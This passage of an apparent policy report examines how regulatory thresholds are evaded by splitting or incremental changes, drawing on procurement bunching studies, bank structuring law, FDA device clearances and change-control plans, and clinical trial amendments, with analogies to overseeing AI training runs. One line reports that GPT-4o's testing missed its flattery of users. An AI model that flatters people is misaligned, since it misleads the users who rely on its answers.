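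If the groups win, the penalties could be large. Earlier in 2026, a federal court in Michigan imposed a $100 million civil penalty on EES Coke Battery for violating New Source Review. That case did not involve splitting a project, but the judge also held several affiliated companies liable because they had so much control over the plant. The same reasoning could make it harder to avoid a threshold by spreading work among related companies.

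### The European test of purpose and effect

The European Union deals with splitting in its directive on environmental impact assessment. Before approving a project that is likely to have significant effects on the environment, a government must have it assessed. For many kinds of project, a country may set size thresholds below which developers normally need no assessment. The European Commission took Ireland to court over its thresholds for projects including forestry and peat extraction. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), the Court of Justice held in 1999 that splitting projects must not defeat the directive's purpose. A country can't use a threshold that lets a series of projects escape assessment when their combined effects are likely to be significant.

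Under the American test, anyone who wants two projects counted as one has to show a technical or economic link between them. The company first decides whether they count as one, and the best evidence is in its engineering studies and budgets, which neighbours and campaigners rarely see. The European principle concerns combined effects, so a challenger can rely on evidence about the land, water or air. It also puts a duty on governments. The Commission sued Ireland over the design of its thresholds, and did not have to prove that any developer had split a project on purpose.

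The American test is probably easier for a company to apply in advance, since the company knows its own plans. A European developer may have to consider other people's projects nearby, and officials have to judge whether the total effect is significant. The European principle also doesn't always settle what counts as one project, as the English case about the relief road and the housing development showed.

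The plant-wide cap that Rasnic proposed for 3M avoids much of this uncertainty. The company knows the limit before it plans anything, and the regulator needs only a reliable total of the plant's emissions. A cap works less well for harms that have no single unit of measurement, such as damage to a bog. The regulator must also choose the right limit at the start, because one set too high would let the company make large changes without review.

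## Public contracts: measured splitting below approval thresholds

The Texas figures include so few data centres that it is hard to say how many would have landed just below a threshold anyway. Public contracts allow a much better estimate, because governments publish records of tens of thousands of them and several countries have introduced or moved a threshold, so economists can compare contracts before and after the change. A public body usually has to hold an open competition for a contract above a certain value. Below that value, officials can use a simpler procedure and often have more freedom to choose the supplier.

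A second set of rules governs changes to a contract the body has already signed. Without them, a firm could win a competition for a small job and then receive a large one.

### One contract under two rules

In the EU, these rules are in Article 72 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014). In the text as it stood at the end of 2020, a public body can make small changes without justifying them on any particular ground. Their value must be below both the sum at which the directive's tendering rules begin to apply and 10% of the initial contract value for goods and services, or 15% for construction works. They must not alter the overall nature of the contract. If there are several changes, the body compares their net total with the limits.

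This is a cumulative rule with a fixed baseline. The body measures every change against the original value, which it updates only if the contract has an indexation clause. Nothing in the article resets the total while the contract lasts.

Two other grounds allow much larger changes. One covers extra work that has become necessary, where switching contractors is not possible for economic or technical reasons and would cause significant inconvenience or duplicate costs. The other covers circumstances that a diligent public body could not have foreseen. On either ground, the price can rise by up to 50% of the original value, and this limit applies to each change separately.

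Suppose a city signs a €10 million contract for a school. The small-change rule allows changes with a net total of just under €1.5 million. The city adds €0.8 million for better windows and €0.6 million for a larger gym, a total of €1.4 million. A €0.3 million car park would bring the total to €1.7 million, so the city has to hold a new competition for it or find another legal ground for adding it. If the city first cuts €0.4 million of landscaping, the net total falls to €1 million and the car park fits under the limit. As with air permits, counting decreases against increases makes room for additions that would otherwise need review.

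Then the builders find contaminated soil that nobody could have foreseen, and removing it costs €4 million. A few months later they find an old mine shaft, which costs another €4.5 million. Each change is below €5 million, so neither needs a new competition, although the contract now costs almost twice the original price. Three more unforeseeable changes of €5 million each wouldn't need one either. The text doesn't specify whether these larger changes count toward the 15% allowance for small ones.

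A city with a half-built school on bad ground can't easily stop and hold a new competition, which is a fair reason not to cap the total value of changes. Protection then comes from the legal grounds required for a change and the requirement to publish a notice of each one in the EU's Official Journal. The directive also says that successive changes must not be "aimed at circumventing" it. Anyone who relies on those words has to show what the city intended, whereas checking the 15% rule only requires adding up the values of the changes.

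A change outside all of these limits is still lawful if it isn't "substantial". One test is whether other firms might have bid, or a different bid might have won, if the change had been part of the original competition. The NRC used similar reasoning to exempt minimal increases in risk.

### How economists measure bunching

The statistics below concern the value of new contracts, not later changes to them. They are evidence of how people respond to approval thresholds in general, but they don't measure how often public bodies abuse Article 72.

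If officials are avoiding a threshold, contracts should pile up just below it, which economists call bunching. To measure bunching, a researcher sorts contracts by value into narrow bins and counts the contracts in each. The counts normally fall as the value rises. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold, and uses it to predict how many contracts those bins would hold if there were no threshold. If the prediction for the last bin below the threshold is 90 contracts and the actual count is 150, the excess is 60.

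Write $C_j$ for the actual count in bin *j*, $\hat{C}_j$ for the predicted count, and *W* for the bins left out below the threshold. The excess number of contracts *B*, and its size *b* relative to the average predicted bin, are

$$B = \sum_{j \in W} (C_j - \hat{C}_j), \qquad b = \frac{B}{\text{average } \hat{C}_j \text{ in } W}$$

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the curve. A World Bank blog post on the method reports the criticism that the method relies on unacknowledged assumptions about the curve's shape. Round numbers also distort the estimate. People like to sign contracts for exactly $100,000, so a threshold at that value would coincide with a small spike even if everyone ignored the threshold.

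Bunching also misses some splitting. An official who divides a $120,000 purchase into two $60,000 contracts adds nothing to the number of contracts just below $100,000.

### The Czech and Hungarian reforms

In July 2006 the Czech Republic introduced a simplified procedure for contracts below new thresholds. Officials could invite at least five firms of their choice instead of opening the competition to everyone, and they estimated the contract's value themselves beforehand. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then bunched just below the thresholds, most clearly in construction and services. The figures that follow come from an earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), and may differ from the published ones.

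The draft covers more than 45,000 purchases between 2005 and 2010, worth about $52 billion. After the reform, there were 581 more construction contracts just below the threshold than the fitted curve predicted, which is more than nine times the curve's average count per bin in that range. The excess was 282 contracts for goods, or two times the average bin, and 501 for services, or three times the average bin. Together, these excess contracts made up about 11% of all contracts that went through the simplified procedure.

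Because the thresholds were new, Palguta and Pertold could also compare the counts with those from before the reform, which doesn't require assuming that the counts would otherwise follow a smooth curve. The number of contracts in the last bin below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. There was no significant excess in 2005. Between 2007 and 2010, the spike in construction contracts stayed at the legal threshold. It would have moved with construction prices if governments had simply wanted many projects of that size. This evidence makes it very likely that the threshold caused the bunching.

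Officials might avoid an open competition to save their office money, to save themselves effort, or to steer the contract to an ally. Palguta and Pertold looked for signs of favoritism by studying firms with bearer shares, which Czech law allowed at the time. These shares belong to whoever holds them, so nobody could check whether an official owned part of the winning firm. The chance that a firm with untraceable owners won the contract roughly tripled just below the threshold. This is indirect evidence of corruption, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for such a large increase.

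In *Discretion and political favoritism*, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) studied later Czech reforms from 2012 and 2016 and again found a concentration of construction contracts.

A similar reform in Hungary let buyers use a procedure with more discretion for contracts below a certain value. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found a jump in the number of contracts at the threshold, which indicates that buyers manipulated contract values to avoid auctions. Szucs also linked the contracts to the winning firms' balance sheets and to records of which firms had politicians among their representatives. A model based on the reform suggested that discretion raised prices and led buyers to choose less productive firms.

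### Smaller contracts or split ones?

A spike just below a threshold shows that people avoid the threshold, but not how. An official who expects to pay $105,000 can buy a little less, or bargain harder, and sign for $99,000. The official can also split the purchase in two. Spending less may be harmless or even welcome, but splitting removes the oversight without reducing the total purchase. The Czech and Hungarian spikes alone are consistent with either response.

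The best evidence on this question comes from Carril's *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2021), which uses records of stand-alone American federal contracts above $5,000 from 2006 to 2016, excluding research and development. Below the "simplified acquisition threshold", officials can work from informal quotations. Above it, they must write an evaluation plan, score formal proposals, and face possible protests from losing firms. The threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year, and the spike in contracts just below it moved too. During 2011 there were spikes at both values, presumably because officials took time to adjust.

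An office that split a purchase into smaller contracts with one firm would sign several contracts with that firm in a year. Carril therefore kept only cases where an office and a firm did business once in a fiscal year, and the spike hardly changed. It also hardly changed when he kept only cases where an office bought a given product once in the year, which should exclude purchases divided among several suppliers.

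Next he used the rise in the threshold to test for splitting. An office that had been splitting $120,000 purchases could now make each one under a single contract. If splitting caused the spikes, the number of contracts should therefore have fallen at the offices with the largest spikes, compared with other offices. It rose instead. Officials could have evaded the first two checks by giving the parts different product codes and different suppliers, or by buying one part before the end of the year and the other after it. This seems unlikely to explain most of a spike so large.

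Carril then estimated what the later distribution would have looked like if the threshold had stayed at $100,000. By this estimate, raising the threshold led to about 4,100 extra contracts a year and more than $520 million in extra spending. About two-thirds of the additional contracts above the old threshold were purchases that agencies would not otherwise have made. A threshold can therefore stop worthwhile activity as well as shrink it, and nobody records the abandoned purchases.

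Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, try to measure the two responses separately in Colombia, using about 116,000 national government contracts from 2018 to March 2024. Colombian buyers have to hold an auction for every purchase, but the auctions become more complicated above each of two thresholds, which depend on the buyer's annual budget. In 2019 the first threshold was $7,112 for a buyer with a budget just under $30.84 million and $11,430 for a buyer just over that budget. The second buyer's contracts around $7,112 therefore show what the first buyer's might have looked like without a threshold there.

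Lowering contract values and splitting contracts should show up differently in the data. If buyers only lower values, contracts move from above the threshold to just below it, and the number of contracts stays the same. If buyers split contracts, the number rises, and the parts may fall well below the threshold.

At the lower threshold, Ivars and Olave Cruz found 931 extra contracts below and 889 missing above, so buyers lowering contract values appears to explain nearly all of the change. At the upper threshold, they found 87 extra and 154 missing. These numbers fit their suggestion that buyers gave up on some purchases better than their suggestion that splitting is the main response there, because splitting should create more contracts than it removes.

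They also searched for split contracts directly. Their program flagged contracts of the same type from the same buyer if their dates and durations differed by no more than seven days and their values by no more than 30%. They call this method naive because a careful official would vary the dates or sizes. Near the upper threshold, the method flagged more splitting among the comparison buyers, who had no threshold at that value, than among the buyers who did. The study is a working paper, some of its checks are not yet done, and its result is much stronger for the lower threshold than for the upper one.

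The best-measured response to these thresholds is mostly to shrink or drop contracts that are slightly too large, rather than split them. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone designing a threshold for training runs, because a developer who trims a 12% extension to 9% has at least made it smaller. But the evidence comes from purchases slightly above the limit, where a small cut is enough to get below it. A developer who wants to double a run would have to give up most of the increase to get below 10%, and bunching studies provide the least evidence about cases that far above the threshold.

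In Ivars and Olave Cruz's model, each extra contract requires the buyer to run another auction, so splitting is worthwhile only when the parts are large enough to justify the extra work. Buyers lower a contract's value when the threshold is small and split the contract when it is large. Making the simple procedure more demanding would discourage splitting, but it would also burden the honest majority, whom the exemption is meant to help.

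### When discretion improves results

It would be natural to assume that contracts below a threshold turn out worse because they get less scrutiny. Carril found the opposite. After 2011, contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 became eligible for the simplified procedure, and their results improved relative to smaller contracts:

| Measure | Change | Relative to the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost overruns | $2,800 less | −32% |
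| Delay | 5.7 days less | −7% |
| Later modifications | 0.07 fewer | −7.5% |
| Chance of termination | 0.1 percentage points lower | −7.5% |
| Share signed in the last week of the fiscal year | 0.88 percentage points lower | −10% |

Carril includes the last measure because earlier research found that agencies make worse purchases when they rush to spend a budget before it expires. Some of the improvement could come from different contracts entering this range after the change, rather than from the procedure. He argues that this is not the main cause, partly because the results barely changed when he compared contracts for the same narrowly defined product and from the same office.

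His model puts the average cost of complying with the full procedure at $12,800 per contract and implies that officials who share the government's aims handle more than 82% of purchases. The best threshold under these estimates would be $345,000, well above the $150,000 then in force. The calculation counts only the government's gains, not what the purchases are worth to citizens.

Italian evidence supports the same conclusion. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared public works on either side of a threshold below which buyers could more easily choose whom to invite. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the results were no worse and may have been better. A column on VoxEU adds that Italy's procurement rules are among the strictest in the world, so avoiding them might improve quality as well as increase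 abuse.

Chile relaxed its procurement rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization Efficiency and Rent Seeking*, by Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega, found that purchases became much faster. Unit prices stayed stable in smaller contracts but rose in larger ones, and contracts bunched just below the threshold.

The Czech and Hungarian results look much worse than the American and Italian ones. A plausible explanation, based on Carril's model, is that freedom from review helps when most officials are trying to do a good job and hurts when many are not. A regulator who sets a threshold is therefore relying on the people whose decisions fall below it to try to do a good job. With contracts, if some of them don't, the government overpays for some office equipment. An average improvement would be less reassuring where a single bad decision could do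 severe harm, because a study of thousands of ordinary cases may not include such a decision.

### Laws against splitting

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation, in the version Carril quotes, forbids officials to break a requirement above the simplified acquisition threshold into smaller purchases "merely" to use the simplified procedure. The word "merely" leaves room for an official who had another reason to buy in parts. Many agencies repeat the ban in their manuals, and suspicions of splitting have led to audits at the housing and veterans' departments.

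The ban may partly explain why Carril found so little sign of splitting. But the ban covered every office in his data, both before and after the threshold moved, so the study can't show what officials would have done without it. Colombia also forbids splitting but lets buyers lower a contract's value, so they have a reason to prefer lowering it even where splitting would be easy.

American bank-reporting law combines a running total with a criminal offence. A bank must report a cash transaction of more than $10,000. It must also treat several deposits as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Two deposits of $6,000 on Tuesday lead to a report, but one on Tuesday and one on Wednesday don't, because the count restarts each day.

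Under 31 U.S.C. 5324, anyone who breaks up transactions to avoid a report commits a crime called structuring, even if the money is legal. The law also applies to people who spread their cash over several banks, each of which adds up only its own transactions. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had paid part of a casino debt with cashier's cheques from different banks, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that a defendant was trying to avoid the report.

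The number of convictions for structuring isn't a measure of how well the offence deters people, because those who structure successfully aren't counted. The tax authorities have also seized money from small businesses that had made a series of deposits below $10,000 from lawful sales. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from illegal sources or money structured to conceal another crime. A series of amounts just below a limit is a good reason to ask questions, but a shop that takes in $9,000 a day produces the same pattern.

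## Medical devices: many small changes and plans approved in advance

The running total in American bank-reporting law restarts every day, but for many medical devices the total of changes runs until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) next clears the device, which may be years later. American law now also lets a device maker get a set of future changes approved in advance.

### When a changed device needs a new clearance

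Many devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The maker needs a new clearance before selling a version with a major change in intended use, or with a change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. The regulation sets no percentage, and FDA defends this flexible wording as better than a rigid list of the changes that need review.

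FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) advises manufacturers on how to decide whether a change to a device needs a new clearance. A change intended to improve safety or effectiveness significantly probably does. For any other change, the manufacturer checks for new risks and for significant shifts in existing ones. If it finds none, it runs its routine tests and reconsiders its decision if the results are unexpected. Good test results don't exempt a change from clearance if it could have a significant effect.

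Relabelling a single-use device as reusable would probably need a new clearance, but relabelling a reusable device as single-use probably wouldn't, because the first review already covered the risks of using the device once.

The rule makes no exception for repairs. If a maker redesigns a part because it has injured patients, the redesign probably needs clearance, even though the old part is worse. This is presumably because a change big enough to help a lot could also do unexpected harm.

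FDA advises makers to compare a device, each time they change it, with the version FDA last cleared, so that the assessment covers every change since then. Suppose a maker of surgical instruments switches to a different steel and, a year later, adopts a harsher sterilisation process. Each change might be safe on its own, but the new steel might not withstand the harsher process. The second assessment can catch this problem because it considers both changes together.

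When a manufacturer plans several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together. The separate assessments address the NRC's worry that a benefit from one change could hide the harm from another.

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (1997) had already told makers to consider the sum of their incremental changes. But there is no common unit for adding a new steel to a new sterilisation process, so the maker's own staff have to judge the total. Their reasoning stays in the company's files, which inspectors can ask to see. FDA receives a description of the smaller changes only when the maker next applies for clearance, which it doesn't have to do unless its changes cross the threshold. By contrast, nuclear operators send the NRC a summary of their smaller changes every two years.

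FDA tried to replace the 1997 guidance in 2011. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), companies claimed the new text would cause an exponential increase in applications, and Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the text by law in 2012. The 2017 version says it makes no significant change in policy.

### Clearance by similarity

Once FDA clears a changed device, that version becomes the new baseline for the cumulative rule, and other makers can use it as a predicate. To count as substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. In a long chain of devices, each can meet that standard when compared with the one before it, even if the last has little in common with the first.

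In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain back from DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. Its predicates, and their predicates in turn, included 95 devices and went back more than five decades. Surgeons had abandoned some of the early metal-on-metal designs because the implants failed too often. DePuy did not have to test the ASR XL in a clinical trial before selling it. The company withdrew it in 2010, after a British registry showed that about 13% of patients had needed a replacement within five years.

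### Heart devices approved through supplements

Devices whose failure could kill, such as pacemakers, usually need premarket approval, a more demanding process that normally requires clinical evidence. The maker files a supplement for later changes that affect safety or effectiveness, though FDA accepts a 30-day notice for some manufacturing changes. FDA therefore sees these changes, unlike the small ones that makers of 510(k) devices approve themselves. But it may approve a long series of changes without ever asking for the evidence that a new device would need.

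Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim measured how long these series get in a 2014 study in *JAMA*. They searched FDA's database for every original approval of a pacemaker, implantable defibrillator or related device from 1979 to 2012, and found 77, with 5,829 supplements. The median original approval had 50 supplements, and makers kept adding them for a median of 15 years. About 37% of the supplements changed the device's design. The researchers also examined 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 of a type used for significant changes, and only 15 included new data from patients.

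For example, FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis as a supplement in 2004, without a clinical trial. The device is a thin wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart. Some of the wires fractured, which could give patients painful, unnecessary shocks or stop the defibrillator from working when they needed it. Medtronic stopped selling the wire in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide.

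### What these studies show about harm

The two studies show that a device can reach patients with little clinical evidence of its own, after a series of approvals that each looked reasonable. They don't show that this causes more harm than full approval would. Rome and colleagues counted approvals rather than injuries, and many of the supplements they counted dealt only with manufacturing. Ardaugh and colleagues chose a hip that had failed, and a successful hip might have an equally complicated series of predecessors. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare failure rates between similar devices approved by the two routes and used in similar patients.

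It is also unclear whether a trial would have caught the problem with the Sprint Fidelis. According to Medtronic's 2007 figures, 97.7% of the wires were still working after 30 months, compared with 99.1% for an older model. In a trial with 300 patients on each wire, that would mean about seven failures compared with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Close monitoring after approval would probably have been more useful than a trial of that size. The case for a trial of the ASR XL is stronger because its failure rate was much higher. In 2016 FDA began to require full premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips.

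The main argument for incremental approval is that it lets devices improve. A maker can switch to a better battery or fix a weak seal without a new clinical trial, which might take years while patients kept receiving the older version. Most of the device also stays the same between versions, so earlier experience with it remains relevant.

But not every change is an improvement. Feng and colleagues point out that manufacturers have made needless modifications to extend patents and make it harder for competitors to compare products. I think the case for the pathway is good when a change is easy to test on a bench, but weaker when its effects appear only after years in the body.

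### Plans approved in advance

The problem comes up more often with software, because a company can retrain a model every month, much more often than it could redesign a hip implant. In December 2022 Congress allowed FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The maker describes future changes that would normally need a new submission, and can then make them without one if it follows the plan. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes a provider defines in advance, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

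Under FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should include a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The details below come from the previous version (2024), which had the same three parts.

The description lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data, accepting images from another brand of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. The maker also says how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

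The method, which FDA calls the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of the update. The maker keeps the test data separate from the training data and sets the acceptance limits beforehand. It compares each new version with the original and the latest one. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it. The maker may rerun the test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, which leaves it some room to explain away a bad result.

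The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of all of them. FDA therefore considers the combined effect before the manufacturer makes the first change.

A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, and FDA can seek to have the device seized. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. A company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version from before the planned changes, until FDA has cleared the updated device in a later submission. This rule keeps the updates from lengthening a chain of predicates unnoticed.

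In that later submission, the maker has to summarise the changes it made under the plan. FDA looks at the device's current characteristics and performance, but doesn't intend to review again whether each change was adequate. This check is less thorough than a full examination of everything changed since the last approval, so the quality of the original limits matters a lot.

### A worked example: Fibresolve

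*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) is a rare published account of an update made under such a plan. The updated device, Fibresolve, reads chest scans and indicates whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the device falls back on the first version when those are missing. The paper lists IMVARIA, the device's maker, among its authors' affiliations.

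The plan required the new version to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, the same floors as for the original. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the previous version on either measure, after allowing for statistical error. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
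| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed the 10-point test because the lower end of each interval is well above −10. But both intervals include zero, so the study doesn't show that the update is an improvement.

The floor is much stricter than the 10-point margin. A version has to identify at least 33 of the 83 patients with the disease to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that its sensitivity is above 30%. The first version found 34 and the second found 37.

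Suppose the plan also allowed retraining, and each new version found two fewer patients than the last. Version 3 would find 35, version 4 would find 33, and version 5 would find 31. Each step would lower sensitivity by 2.4 points. If the statistical error stayed about the same as in the real comparison, every version would pass the 10-point test against the previous one. Version 5 would also pass against version 1, because it finds only three fewer patients. But version 5 would not meet the floor, so the decline would stop at version 4.

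A fixed floor therefore limits the total decline however many updates the maker releases. It doesn't protect improvements, since version 4 lost everything version 2 gained. Version 5 would also have failed a comparison with the best version so far, because a drop of six patients is 7.2 points before allowing for error. If the device improved a lot, that comparison would become the stricter test.

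The choice of test patients matters as much as the limits. If a maker tests 20 candidates that each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. If the maker also uses the same 300 patients every time, developers can gradually learn which changes suit those patients. Feng and colleagues avoid this in their own policies by testing a version only on data collected after the maker has proposed it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that they reused the original patients and so did not carry out a new independent validation. But finding several hundred new patients with a confirmed diagnosis for each update would be expensive.

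Medicine also changes over time. The Fibresolve patient records date from 2005 to 2018, and newer scanners or a different mix of patients could change the results. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that methods like those of Feng and colleagues control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues add that if the ranking of versions keeps changing, it becomes hard even to say which approvals were mistakes. FDA asks makers how they will add newer data or replace old data. Updating the data helps, but it makes results from different years harder to compare.

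### How many devices have plans

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where a device often has one narrow task and hospitals already store the images needed to test it. FDA finished its guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

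The count doesn't show how many makers have used their plans, or how patients fared afterwards. By mid-2025 FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI-enabled devices, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. One published update that met its limits is not enough evidence to judge how well the plans work.

### What a plan needs

By law, a change made under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give general permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. A fixed use makes it possible to approve changes in advance. Fibresolve, for example, is used to answer one yes-or-no question about a known group of patients, so FDA can decide beforehand what would count as a worse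 answer.

Unlike a medical device, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed use. Users find new purposes for it after release, and training that makes it better at fixing software may also make it better at breaking into computers. A developer could set acceptance limits for a hundred tasks and still leave out an important behavior, as OpenAI did with flattery in GPT-4o.

A plan also needs a measurable outcome. In the Fibresolve study, 94.7% of patients had surgical tissue samples to support the diagnosis, so the researchers could count the device's mistakes with some confidence. Even in medicine, the outcome can't always be measured. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer whose results would affect what patients and doctors do next, which could make it impossible to find out what would have happened otherwise. AI developers face a harder version of this problem when they want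 to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because they can't let people try to build one and count the successes.

Some parts of AI training suit a plan approved in advance. A developer could get approval to retrain how a model refuses dangerous requests, under a plan that specifies a fixed set of test requests, a minimum refusal rate, and comparisons with both the approved version and the best one so far. The approval would cover only what those tests measure, so a change that gave the model new tools would still need separate review.

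Tests would also have to start earlier. Fibresolve's maker can test a finished version before any patient depends on it, but a model that can act on computers might do harm during training. A plan for a training run would therefore need limits that apply at intermediate points and an instruction to stop the run if the model crosses one.

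## Clinical trials: amendments to an approved protocol

Fibresolve's maker had to set its pass marks before testing the new version. The sponsor of a clinical trial (the company or institution responsible for it) likewise fixes most of the study before the first patient joins. It writes a protocol that specifies who can take part, which treatment they get, what the researchers will measure and when, and how they will analyse the results. The trial's main conclusion rests on one or a few measurements, called primary outcomes, and the others are secondary outcomes. Because the protocol describes a test, the rules for amending it have to protect the credibility of the result as well as the patients.

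### Substantial and minor changes

In the EU, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) defines a "substantial modification" as a change likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability and robustness of the data. The sponsor needs approval before making one. It can make smaller changes without approval, but if they matter for supervision of the trial, it has to record them in the EU's trial database. Like the nuclear rule's criterion on methods of evaluation, the data criterion means that a sponsor needs approval for a change likely to weaken the test substantially, even if patients stay as safe as before.

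This rule applies to each change separately and sets no numerical threshold. A sponsor could drop one follow-up visit in March and another in June, and the definition doesn't require it to consider the two together. The baseline also changes, because the regulation counts each later version as part of the protocol. The Council of the EU's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026) shows a European Commission proposal that would add a term for a modification submitted while an earlier one is still pending. Reviewers would then have to decide whether to compare the second change with the approved protocol or with the protocol as it would read if the first change were approved.

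According to UCSF's *Protocol Amendments*, American sponsors send FDA an amendment for changes that significantly affect the safety of participants, the scope of the investigation or its scientific quality. In phase 1 trials, which are usually the first in humans, only the safety criterion applies. Under 21 CFR 312.30, the sponsor can make the change once it has submitted the amendment to FDA and the ethics board has approved it, without waiting for FDA's approval.

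In the United States, the ethics board has to approve minor changes too. WCG, a company that runs such boards, notes that the only exception is a change needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard, which investigators can make first and report afterwards. But the board's chair or one experienced member can approve a minor change alone, in what is called expedited review. Only the full board can reject one. Small changes therefore get a quicker review instead of an exemption, and somebody outside the trial sees each one.

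ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on trial conduct that regulators agreed on in January 2025, also calls for ethics approval before a change, except when the change responds to an immediate hazard or is purely logistical or administrative.

Four common amendments would probably be classified like this:

| Amendment | EU | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new hospital joins the trial | Substantial | Sponsor notifies FDA within 30 days of adding the investigator; an ethics board approves the site |
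| A larger sample | Substantial if the increase affects risk or the strength of the results | FDA amendment if the increase is significant |
| A later measurement date | Substantial for a primary outcome, perhaps minor for a secondary one | FDA amendment if it significantly affects scientific quality |
| A new primary outcome | Substantial | FDA amendment |

The EU regulation names new sites, and the other EU entries apply the regulation's general definition. Yet a new site is probably the least likely of the four changes to alter the trial's conclusion. Britain moved new sites to the lower tier for drug trials in 2020, according to *Amendments* (2026), a page from the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees ethical review there. Non-substantial amendments rose from 9,803 in 2018 to 13,984 in 2024. The HRA attributes much of the increase to the reclassification, so these totals are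 a poor guide to how much researchers were changing their trials.

### How often protocols change

The latest large study is *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact on Clinical Trial Performance* (Getz, Smith et al., 2024), from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. It covers 950 protocols and 2,188 amendments from 16 drug companies and research contractors. The share of protocols with at least one amendment rose from 57% in 2015 to 76%, and the average number of amendments rose from 2.1 to 3.3. The 3.3 average probably leaves out protocols with no amendments, because 2,188 amendments across 950 protocols is only 2.3 each.

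Getz's *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2023) reports that companies substantially amended 82% of their phase III protocols, and almost 90% of those for phase II, at least once. The companies chose the protocols at random but coded the data themselves, counting an amendment as substantial if it applied worldwide and needed outside approval.

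The companies judged 77% of their amendments unavoidable. That figure may be too high, since the most common reasons for amending included changes in the companies' own strategy.

An amendment took an average of 260 days to get its last approval. For 215 of those days, some hospitals were working under the new protocol and others under the old one, so the baseline for the next change could differ between hospitals.

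Publicly funded trials change about as often. Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues examined 100 British trials in *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (2026) and found that 90 had changed their methods after ethical approval. They counted 846 changes, of which 348 were clarifications. Of the changes that could be dated, 45% were made within the first year, when hospitals begin to recruit patients and find out which instructions don't work. Trial teams gave a reason for only 24% of all the changes.

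Mott and colleagues also report that British ethics committees reviewed 2,674 new studies and 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22. Reviewers who handle amendments can easily spend more time on them than on the original plans.

### Why timing matters more than cost

Suppose the protocol for a painkiller trial makes pain at week 12 the primary outcome. Before anyone enrols, the sponsor moves the measurement to week 24. This costs more because it requires more visits and perhaps more treatment, but the trial is still a fair test. Now suppose the researchers measure pain at weeks 4, 8, 12 and 24 as planned, find that the drug beat the placebo only at week 24, and then make week 24 the primary outcome. This change costs nothing because they already have the data, but it can make a failed trial look successful.

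Researchers usually accept a 5% chance that a useless drug will appear to affect the primary outcome. Choosing that outcome after seeing the results raises the chance, because any of several candidates could show an effect by luck. With four independent candidates, the chance that a useless drug appears to affect at least one is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%, and with 14 it is 51%. Real outcomes are usually related, since a patient in pain at week 8 is often still in pain at week 12, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5% unless the candidates all give the same answer.

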